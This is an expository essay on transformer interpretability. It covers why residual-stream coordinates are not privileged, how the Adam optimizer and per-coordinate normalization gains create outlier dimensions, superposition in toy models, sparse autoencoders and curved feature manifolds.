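LayerNorm did not cause the outliers in the model that Elhage and colleagues tested. It was an obvious candidate because it subtracts the average and applies a separate gain to each coordinate. They replaced it with a version that subtracts nothing and has a single gain for the whole vector, so it is identical in every orthonormal basis. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its outliers were at least as heavy.

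Rounding was another possible explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose some of it when they add large numbers to small ones, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help the model. To test this, they rotated the trained model with the single-gain normalization, using the procedure derived above. The prediction loss rose slightly on average, but the increase was tiny compared with a baseline of 3.02 and smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starting weights.

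The experiment shows that a trained model can be rotated, although many readers take the outlier findings to mean that it cannot. The stored basis has unusual statistics, but the model does not depend on it. Engineers use this fact in quantization, which compresses a model by storing each number with only a few bits. A single huge value stretches the scale so much that most other values round to the same few levels. Ashkboos and colleagues solved this in trained Llama-2 models by merging the gains into the weights and then applying a rotation that spreads each coordinate evenly over the others. The outliers disappeared from the stream and the output stayed the same, apart from rounding. Their 70-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks with 4-bit numbers.

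Rounding could still have mattered during training, so Elhage and colleagues trained two further models with fixed random rotations built in. The first used a shared rotation. It applied one matrix to each block's output as it entered the stream and the transpose to each block's input from the stream, so all the blocks computed in one basis while the stream used another. The second used independent rotations, a different one at every such point, so no two blocks worked in the same basis. Both models learned essentially as well as the ordinary one, so a transformer evidently does not need a common set of meaningful axes to train.

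In both models, the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. When the researchers looked at the shared-rotation model's vectors in the basis where the blocks compute, they found outliers about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. The same check on the independent-rotation model found only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Outliers thus arise in the basis in which the blocks' weights are stored, and mainly when many layers share that basis. The most likely remaining cause was the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, but said they had not proved it.

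### Why Adam depends on the axes

Training repeatedly computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error would change with each weight. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam also adjusts the step for each weight separately:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Updates are therefore sizeable even for weights with consistently small gradients.

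With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent subtracts (0.3, 0.4). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0) and gradient descent subtracts (0.5, 0), which is the same step. In the simplest form of Adam, the running averages cover only the current step and $\epsilon$ is negligible, so each nonzero gradient component is divided by its absolute value. Adam then subtracts (0.1, 0.1) in the original axes and (0.1, 0) in the rotated ones. The second step is (0.06, 0.08) in the original axes, so rotating the axes changed the direction of Adam's step.

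Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short general proof for gradient descent. If we write the weights as $Rw$ instead of $w$, the gradient becomes $R\nabla f(w)$, and the update is

$$Rw - \eta R\nabla f(w) = R\,(w - \eta\nabla f(w)).$$

This is a rotated copy of the ordinary update. The same is true of every later step, and so of the whole training run. The proof fails for Adam because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that the exceptions are changes that only reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

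The proof applies to the residual stream because rotating the stream amounts to rotating the weights connected to it. The usual random starting weights have no preferred direction. If normalization also has no separate gain for each coordinate, gradient descent is exactly as likely to produce any rotated copy of a model as the model itself, so it has no tendency to put large features on the coordinate axes. Adam does not guarantee this symmetry, which explains how it can create outlier dimensions but not why they grow so large.

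Training the same small model with each optimizer gives a direct test. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, Adam produced clear outliers and an excess kurtosis above 100. With momentum gradient descent, which also uses a running average of gradients but does not rescale the update to each weight individually, excess kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth of the steps, so researchers rarely train language models with gradient descent, and this comparison exists only at a small scale.

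Other experiments show that Adam benefits from the axes in which developers store the weights. Maes and colleagues ran Adam in a randomly rotated weight space. When the rotation mixed all the model's weights, training slowed by 16% for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96% for a small image model. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) also reports much slower training for GPT-2 with rotated weights. The choice of axes can also affect what a network learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) reports that, in a simple classification problem, a slight rotation of the data made Adam's solution worse than gradient descent's.

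These slowdowns are compatible with the normal training of Elhage and colleagues' rotated models. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the vectors that pass between blocks and let Adam update the weights along their usual axes, whereas Maes and colleagues changed the axes of the updates. Maes and colleagues also tried a narrower rotation that mixes only the weights leading into the same neuron. For an MLP neuron, this is equivalent to choosing new axes for the stream that supplies its input. This rotation caused no significant slowdown, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Adam's advantage therefore seems to depend little on the stream's particular coordinates, at least on the input side.

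Singh looked for the same effect inside attention heads. A head's attention weights depend on the product of two matrices, so rotating both in the matching way does not change the output. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function but differed by such a rotation. The pairs stayed together under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training with Adam their products were 56% apart. A control pair that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million separated far less at that first step, so rounding error did not cause the separation. These rotations act inside each head, not on the residual stream, but the experiment confirms that Adam can turn an arbitrary choice of axes into a lasting difference between models.

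### Outliers in models trained with Muon

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reports that some recent large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4, use an optimizer called Muon. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It decomposes the averaged gradient matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains their strengths, and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update, which gives every direction equal strength. If we rotate the gradient, the update rotates with it. Like gradient descent, Muon therefore has no preferred axes, but it is fast enough for large models. Developers usually keep Adam for the embeddings, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

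Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured outliers in 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Besides changing the optimizer, they tried a normalization with a single gain for the whole vector. They also tried an extra learned matrix between the embeddings and the stream, which can spread outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates.

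| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for everything | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus extra matrix | 703.23 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus single gain | 66.69 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam everywhere except in the embeddings made little difference. Replacing it there too cut the excess kurtosis by four-fifths, to 361, which is still far from zero. Adam is therefore an important cause of outliers but apparently not the only one. Separate gains are a likely second cause, because they give each coordinate its own parameter under any optimizer. Outliers persisted when Elhage and colleagues removed the separate gains but kept Adam, and some remained when Park and colleagues did the reverse. Park and colleagues' comparison does not include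 the cleanest test, which would use Muon for everything and a single gain.

The model with all the changes averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model, so outliers are not necessary for good performance. Park and colleagues then trained a model of this kind on a trillion tokens, and outliers still did not appear. They did not test other model sizes.

These results suggest that the large models now trained with Muon may still have outlier dimensions, particularly if Adam handles their embeddings. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares the two optimizers in fine-tuning and finds small, mixed differences in kurtosis. It was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, lower with Adam on two, and nearly equal on the other two.

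### Separate training runs

If the rotation argument is right and the axes are arbitrary, two models that differ only in their random starting weights might represent much the same things along unrelated axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters and a stream of width 512. McCann gave the models the same text and, for each pair, computed the rotation that best maps one model's stream onto the other's.

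If each dimension in one model matched the same-numbered dimension in the other, the fitted rotation would be the identity matrix. The fitted rotations were on average 31.99 away from the identity, about as far as a random rotation would be ($\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$). This distance alone is weak evidence about whether dimensions have fixed meanings, because it would also be about 32 if they did and the models merely stored them in a different, random order.

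McCann's comparison with reorderings is more informative. Even the closest reordering was 29.6 from the fitted rotation, about as far as expected for a random rotation. The distance would have been zero if the fitted rotation were a pure reordering, and only about 22.6 if half the dimensions had also flipped sign. Most dimensions in one model therefore have no single counterpart in another. A few outlier dimensions could still match, because they would barely affect a distance computed over all 512.

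McCann also claims that the models represent the same features once we undo the rotation. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a stream vector from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one Pythia model rebuilt the other models' streams badly, and from the third layer's output onward it did worse than predicting the average vector. With the fitted rotation applied, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance in those streams.

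A high score may show only that the rotation lined up the directions in which the streams vary most. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, the autoencoder accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real data. A stricter test is whether the same dictionary entry is active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, and 15% to 51% of entries, depending on the layer, reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation explains a good part of the difference between the models but leaves a lot unexplained.

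The axes also change meaning during a single training run. At one layer of a Pythia model, the best-fitting rotation between an early checkpoint and the final one was a distance of 16.8 from the identity, about half the distance between separate models. McCann had only one such pair of checkpoints. Nobody has yet repeated the study on models above 10 billion parameters, where Jamali and colleagues found most of their responsive dimensions.

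### Privileged and aligned bases

A basis can be privileged without being aligned. In an aligned basis, the axes coincide with meaningful features, as they do in the original version of the false-belief and apples model.

Suppose we add a third coordinate to the rotated version of that model and set it to 20 for every story. The false-belief story without apples becomes (1.41, 1.41, 20). The third axis is special, and any measure of outliers will detect it. But it carries no information about the story, and the other two coordinates are as mixed as before. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where one coordinate is 20 and the other 1,279 are ordinary. The kurtosis of 74 is strong evidence of a privileged basis, even though those 1,279 coordinates could be in a random basis.

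Kurtosis measures how a token's activity is distributed over the coordinates, not what any coordinate responds to. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, at least 95% of the dimensions in a typical layer were not outliers. McCann's results make widespread alignment even less likely, at least in small models. If training regularly gave each dimension its own feature, separate runs should have come closer to producing the same dimensions in a different order.

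The outliers refute the stronger claim that stored coordinates can never be special. Adam and separate gains can both lead training to favour the stored axes, so some features may lie close to them. Ablating the dimensions that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected for language did far more damage than ablating random ones, so some stored dimensions matter more than others for a particular ability. But a privileged basis does not establish that a given dimension has a meaning of its own, which has to be tested empirically.

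For false beliefs, the relevant evidence would be a difference between true-belief and false-belief stories that is more concentrated on the stored axes than on randomly rotated ones. Jamali and colleagues tested only the stored axes, so the responsive dimensions they found cannot establish this.

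## The case for sparse features

If the stored axes have no guaranteed meaning, researchers can look for meaningful directions instead. In the false-belief and apples example, rotation changed the coordinates of the false-belief direction but not the value a researcher would measure along it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from word vectors. Starting with the vector for "king", subtracting the vector for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. A researcher with labelled examples can find such a direction by subtraction. But most of what a language model represents has no labels, and there may be far more features than dimensions. Researchers who favour sparse features therefore try to learn the directions from the model's activations.

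### Five features in two dimensions

A stream of width *d* has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can store more features than that. They used artificial data, so they knew exactly which features each example contained. An example is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress this list to $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover it. With vectors written as columns, it computes

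$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ measures how far $h$ extends along each of these directions. The bias $b$ is a learned constant for each feature, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by the feature's importance $I_i$:

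$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

When a network has two dimensions to represent five features of different importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more than two.

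Features stored in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Each feature therefore has a small positive component along the two neighbouring directions and a larger negative component along the other two. The table shows what the network recovers when the stored directions have length 1, the bias is zero and each active feature has strength 1.

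| Active features | Measured along the five directions | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| First and second | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| First and third | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the errors are modest, and a slightly negative bias can reduce them further. When the first and third are active together, recovery fails because the absent second feature appears three times as strong as either of them. Superposition therefore needs sparse features, which are rarely active together. If each feature is active 10% of the time, two or more coincide in only about 8% of examples, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

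Elhage and colleagues also explain the role of importance. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second sum, the interference, rises when their directions overlap. Here the ReLU keeps negative overlaps from adding to the second sum, so two features that point in opposite directions interfere only when both are active. An important feature adds more to the first sum if the network drops it, and more to the second if others interfere with it. In larger versions of the experiment, the less important features therefore enter superposition first as sparsity rises, and the most important ones keep their own dimensions for longer. With two features and one dimension, rising sparsity abruptly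 switches the best solution from dropping one feature to storing both in opposite directions.

The researchers also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, and five features at 0.4 each fill the two dimensions. A feature in an opposite pair gets half a dimension.

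Only $W^\top W$ affects the output, and it stays the same if we rotate all the stored directions together, so the pentagon can sit at any angle to the axes. In the false-belief and apples model, undoing the rotation would give each feature its own coordinate again. No rotation can do this for the pentagon, because an axis can be perpendicular to at most one of its five directions. Each coordinate therefore responds to at least four features at every angle. Superposition thus strengthens the case against coordinates, because they are polysemantic whichever axes we choose.

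Elhage and colleagues warn that they don't know how much of this carries over to real networks. The data are artificial, and the network's only task is to recover its input. Interference may also complicate the study of real models in ways this experiment doesn't cover. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes unwanted connections between features as a central obstacle to explaining how a model behaves in general, rather than on single examples.

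### Nearly perpendicular directions

Interference is severe in the pentagon because the space has only two dimensions. A language model has thousands, and in a space that large almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular.

Two random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, which puts the angle between them within about one degree of a right angle. To derive this, we can turn the axes so that the first vector is (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so their average is 1/4,096, and the typical size of a coordinate is the square root of this, 1/64 or about 0.016.

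Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions a space can hold grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If we drew a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, any given one would almost certainly have a cosine below 0.1 with all the others.

Sparsity still matters, because small overlaps add up. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, each adds about 1/64 with a random sign to the measurement of a feature, and the total is typically $\sqrt{k}/64$. For 100 active features this is 0.16, which a threshold can remove. For 4,096 it is 1, as large as the feature being measured. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) says that superposition works when there are far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than combinations of active features.

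Given these numbers, single dimensions are hard to study. Unless training has aligned a stored axis with a feature, the axis is like a random direction. Each feature is then spread thinly over the coordinates, as in the rotation argument. With superposition, each coordinate also contains a little of far more than 4,096 features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares such a coordinate to a projection that mixes several variables. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists describe units that respond to several things as having "mixed selectivity".

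Suppose a model has a feature for false beliefs, with strength 1 in false-belief stories and 0 in the rest, and that a different set of 100 other features is active in each story. A typical dimension shifts by 1/64 between the two kinds of story, while the other features make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.16, ten times as much. Even the most favourable of the 4,096 dimensions shifts by only about 0.06, a little over a third of a standard deviation. Along the feature's own direction, the fluctuation is still 0.16 but the shift is 1, which is more than six standard deviations. Real features are not random directions of equal strength, but the example shows how a distinction that is very hard to detect in any single dimension can be easy to detect along the feature's direction.

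### How a sparse autoencoder works

Finding the right direction without labels is feasible if only a few features are active at once. A stream vector has 4,096 numbers, but a million features have a million unknown strengths, so infinitely many combinations of strengths fit the vector. Few of those combinations are sparse enough to qualify. Mathematicians study this problem as compressed sensing, and the standard tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE.

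An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its first half, the encoder, turns a stream vector $x$ (a row of numbers again) into a much longer list $f$ of feature activations. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each row $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the stream, and together the rows make up the dictionary. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimizes

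$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second, called an L1 penalty, rewards lists with few and small activations. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) include the length of $d_i$ in the penalty because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

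In the pentagon, the first and third features, each at strength 1, together produce exactly the same vector as the second feature alone at strength 0.62, so no method could tell the two cases apart from that vector. For an SAE with the five correct directions, the penalty would be 2λ for the first explanation and 0.62λ for the second, so it would favour the second. This is correct if the features are sparse, but not if the first and third often occur together.

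The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. If a single feature has true strength $a$ and a direction of length 1, the loss for an activation $f$ is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9.

Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, used a JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold $\theta$ for each feature:

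$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the first row of the pentagon table, the encoder has to keep the 1 and remove the two values of 0.31. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes them but also lowers the 1 to 0.69. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, or TopK with $k = 1$, leaves the 1 unchanged and sets the other values to zero.

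The JumpReLU version penalizes the number of active features instead of their size. This count doesn't change gradually as a threshold moves, so it provides no gradient for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated a gradient from values near the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, their SAEs reconstructed the activations at least as well as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. People and automated raters rated randomly chosen features from the two designs about equally interpretable. Researchers still use the older design, for example in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models.

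### Sparse features under rotation

Suppose we rotate every stream vector, replacing $x$ with $xR$, as in the argument against raw coordinates. We can build a matching SAE by replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $R^\top W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}}R$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ with $b_{\text{dec}}R$. The encoder then computes

$$(xR)(R^\top W_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}},$$

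so every feature has the same activation as before, whether the encoder uses a ReLU, TopK or a JumpReLU. The decoder returns $\hat{x}R$, the rotated version of the old reconstruction. Rotation preserves lengths, so the reconstruction error and the lengths of the directions are unchanged, and so is the whole loss. The best possible dictionary for the rotated stream is a rotated copy of the best one for the original.

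If the model is rotated, a feature that is active in false-belief stories and inactive in others has a counterpart that is active in exactly the same stories, while a raw coordinate may not. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer sparse features, but it also applies to any direction that rotates with the data, such as the difference between two average activations.

The derivation shows that a matching SAE exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find it. Researchers usually train SAEs from random starting weights with Adam, whose updates depend on the axes. Even when McCann applied one dictionary to several Pythia models, their features agreed only partially after rotation.

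Like an MLP neuron, an SAE feature has input weights, a nonlinearity and output weights, and it can be completely inactive. This makes it more like a biological neuron than a residual stream coordinate is. However, biological neurons and MLP neurons are part of the original system, while researchers add the SAE afterwards to a model that runs without it. SAE features are hypotheses about the model's own representation, so, unlike coordinates, they need evidence that their directions have a consistent meaning and that changing them changes what the model does.

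### The first dictionaries

Two groups published such evidence in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two Pythia models, with widths of 512 and 1,024. Their comparison is the more relevant of the two here because it includes the stored coordinates.

To score each unit, a language model read passages where the unit was active, wrote a description, and used the description to predict the unit's activation on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. The test compared 150 SAE features with the same number of stored coordinates, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). In the early layers, SAE features scored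 far higher than all of these. By layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the final layer they offered little improvement. Scores also varied widely between features. The first five in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

One SAE feature was active almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as expected for the apostrophe in "let's" or a possessive. By contrast, the coordinate of the model's activations that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different levels of activation. The SAE feature didn't cover every apostrophe, since other features handled those in "I'll" and "don't".

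Cunningham and colleagues also tested how groups of features affect the model's predictions. They gave the model sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and then replaced some of the stream's contents with those from a version that mentions Vanessa instead of Bob. They needed to replace fewer SAE features than PCA components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa version.

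In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied MLP neurons rather than the residual stream. Their one-layer transformer had 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features.

Their best-known example is a feature that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. When the researchers searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron, they found only one containing Arabic script, so a study of single neurons would almost certainly have missed the feature.

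The researchers then compared features and neurons more broadly. One of them rated 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 meant quite interpretable, and 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The samples came from the full range of activation levels, which matters because polysemantic neurons can look interpretable if one examines only their strongest activations. Relying on a single rater from the team weakens the design, but automated scoring also favoured the features.

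Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with different random starting weights and a separate dictionary for it. The second dictionary also had an Arabic-script feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. This is much better agreement than McCann found for matching entries across the Pythia models, but Bricken and colleagues had chosen the feature partly because it was easy to identify.

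One way to measure how much of the model the dictionary captures is to replace the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction. With this replacement, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

### Larger models

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

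The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In a test closer to social reasoning, the model read that John wants to be alone and had to complete "John feels". Of the two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad", one responds to a wish for solitude and the other to expressions of sadness.

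The researchers also checked whether these features duplicated existing units. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest dictionary, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The features did not correlate strongly with any stored coordinate of the residual stream either. If the stored axes were aligned with the features that SAEs find, this check should have revealed it.

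Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between features and dimensions. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on one unit at a time and recorded the best result, similar to how Jamali and colleagues searched for belief-responsive dimensions. The best SAE feature did substantially better than the best residual-stream dimension in GPT-2 small, and features also did better in GPT-4. Some of the advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from, since a dictionary has many more features than the stream has dimensions.

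Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. Its reconstructions kept 98.2% of the model's performance by a measure similar to Bricken and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues consider such figures flattering because the baseline is deleting the whole residual stream, which does so much damage. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power, so the dictionary leaves out things that matter a good deal. Other tests of SAEs have also had mixed results, and some of those tests concern belief features directly.

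### Features on curved surfaces

Some of the strongest recent work on sparse features also challenges the idea that each feature is a single direction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. The paper identifies ten features that track this count in a dictionary of 10 million, learned by a relative of the SAE called a crosscoder. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap so that usually two features are active at once.

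They then averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions captured 95% of the variation among them. The curve is an example of a manifold, a smooth curve or surface that may bend through a larger space. The ten features act like markers along the curve, and the residual stream's position between two markers determines how active each of those two features is.

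The counts may lie on a curve because a straight line would limit how neurons can respond to them. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, and along a straight line a weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay constant. No neuron could respond most strongly to a count of 50 and less to 20 and 100. On a suitably curved path, each count can be the farthest point in some direction. Giving all 150 counts perpendicular directions would also work but would take 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a good compromise between keeping counts distinguishable and using few dimensions.

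A linear regression on the residual stream predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985, so a researcher who stopped there might overlook the curve and conclude that one direction represents the count.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses this representation. Ablating the curve's subspace did substantial harm only when the next token should have been a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for a different count changed where the model broke the line, even when the replacement was confined to the six dimensions. These tests are more specific than the theory-of-mind ablations, in which removing random dimensions sometimes did as much damage.

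Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. Both cover a continuous quantity with overlapping ranges, and the features for higher counts have wider ranges, as is often the case in biological number perception. Researchers can describe the same representation as ten features or as one curve. The curve is the simpler description when they can find it, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a "complexity tax".

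Curved representations also occur outside counting. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found them in Llama-3.1-8B for colours, temperatures, ages and days of the week. The days form a circle, as earlier work had reported. Moving the residual stream gradually from its average for Wednesday to its average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly.

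A circle of weekdays shows why SAEs have trouble with such shapes. The circle lies in a plane, so an SAE could represent every point on it using four directions (say north, south, east and west) with non-negative activations. None of the four would stand for a particular day. The SAE could also learn seven directions, one per day. Bhalla and colleagues call the first solution capture and the second tiling. In practice, they found a fragmented mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where many redundant features are active at once and differ in how specific they are.

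In artificial data with known manifolds, the SAE captured the manifolds best when it had about four active features per example, the number Bhalla and colleagues had set for the test. With fewer active features, unrelated manifolds had to share them, and with more, individual features became less specific. The researchers could still recover the manifolds by grouping features according to how often they were active together. They suggest that separate SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features because different sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well.

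On this view, the basic unit is a group of features, or the subspace they span, and a single sparse feature may be only part of it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* is more optimistic about individual features and notes that sparse coding can still find local structure where features are not single directions. Neither position supports treating a stored coordinate as the unit, because rotating the residual stream rotates a subspace just as it rotates a direction, and a curve inside the subspace keeps its shape. For false beliefs, a single direction might be enough to separate true from false, while representing what Tom believes about the jar could take several.

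## The case for MLP neurons

Sparse features keep their activations when the residual stream rotates, but researchers have to add them to a finished model, whereas MLP neurons are already part of it. On this view, a transformer's units comparable to cells are inside the MLP blocks, just after the nonlinearity, and not in the residual stream.

### Why a nonlinearity fixes the axes

The architecture gives the residual stream no preferred axes because every block takes its input through a weight matrix, and a matrix can absorb a rotation. A function that acts on each number separately cannot. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, so that $z = (1, -1)$. We apply the ReLU and the 45-degree rotation $R$ from the false-belief and apples example in both orders:

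$$\text{ReLU}(zR) = \text{ReLU}(1.41,\ 0) = (1.41,\ 0), \qquad \text{ReLU}(z)R = (1,\ 0)R = (0.71,\ 0.71).$$

The results differ, and no further rotation could make them agree, because rotations preserve length and these vectors have lengths of 1.41 and 1. If we undo the rotation after the ReLU, (1.41, 0) turns back into (1, −1) instead of the (1, 0) we get without rotating. The rotated vector had no negative entry for the ReLU to set to zero, so the −1 returns when we rotate back.

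We can reorder the neurons without changing the block's output, or double a ReLU neuron's input weights and halve its output weights, but we can't mix one neuron with another. The neurons therefore form a privileged basis whichever optimizer the developers use, whereas the residual stream's outlier dimensions depend on training.

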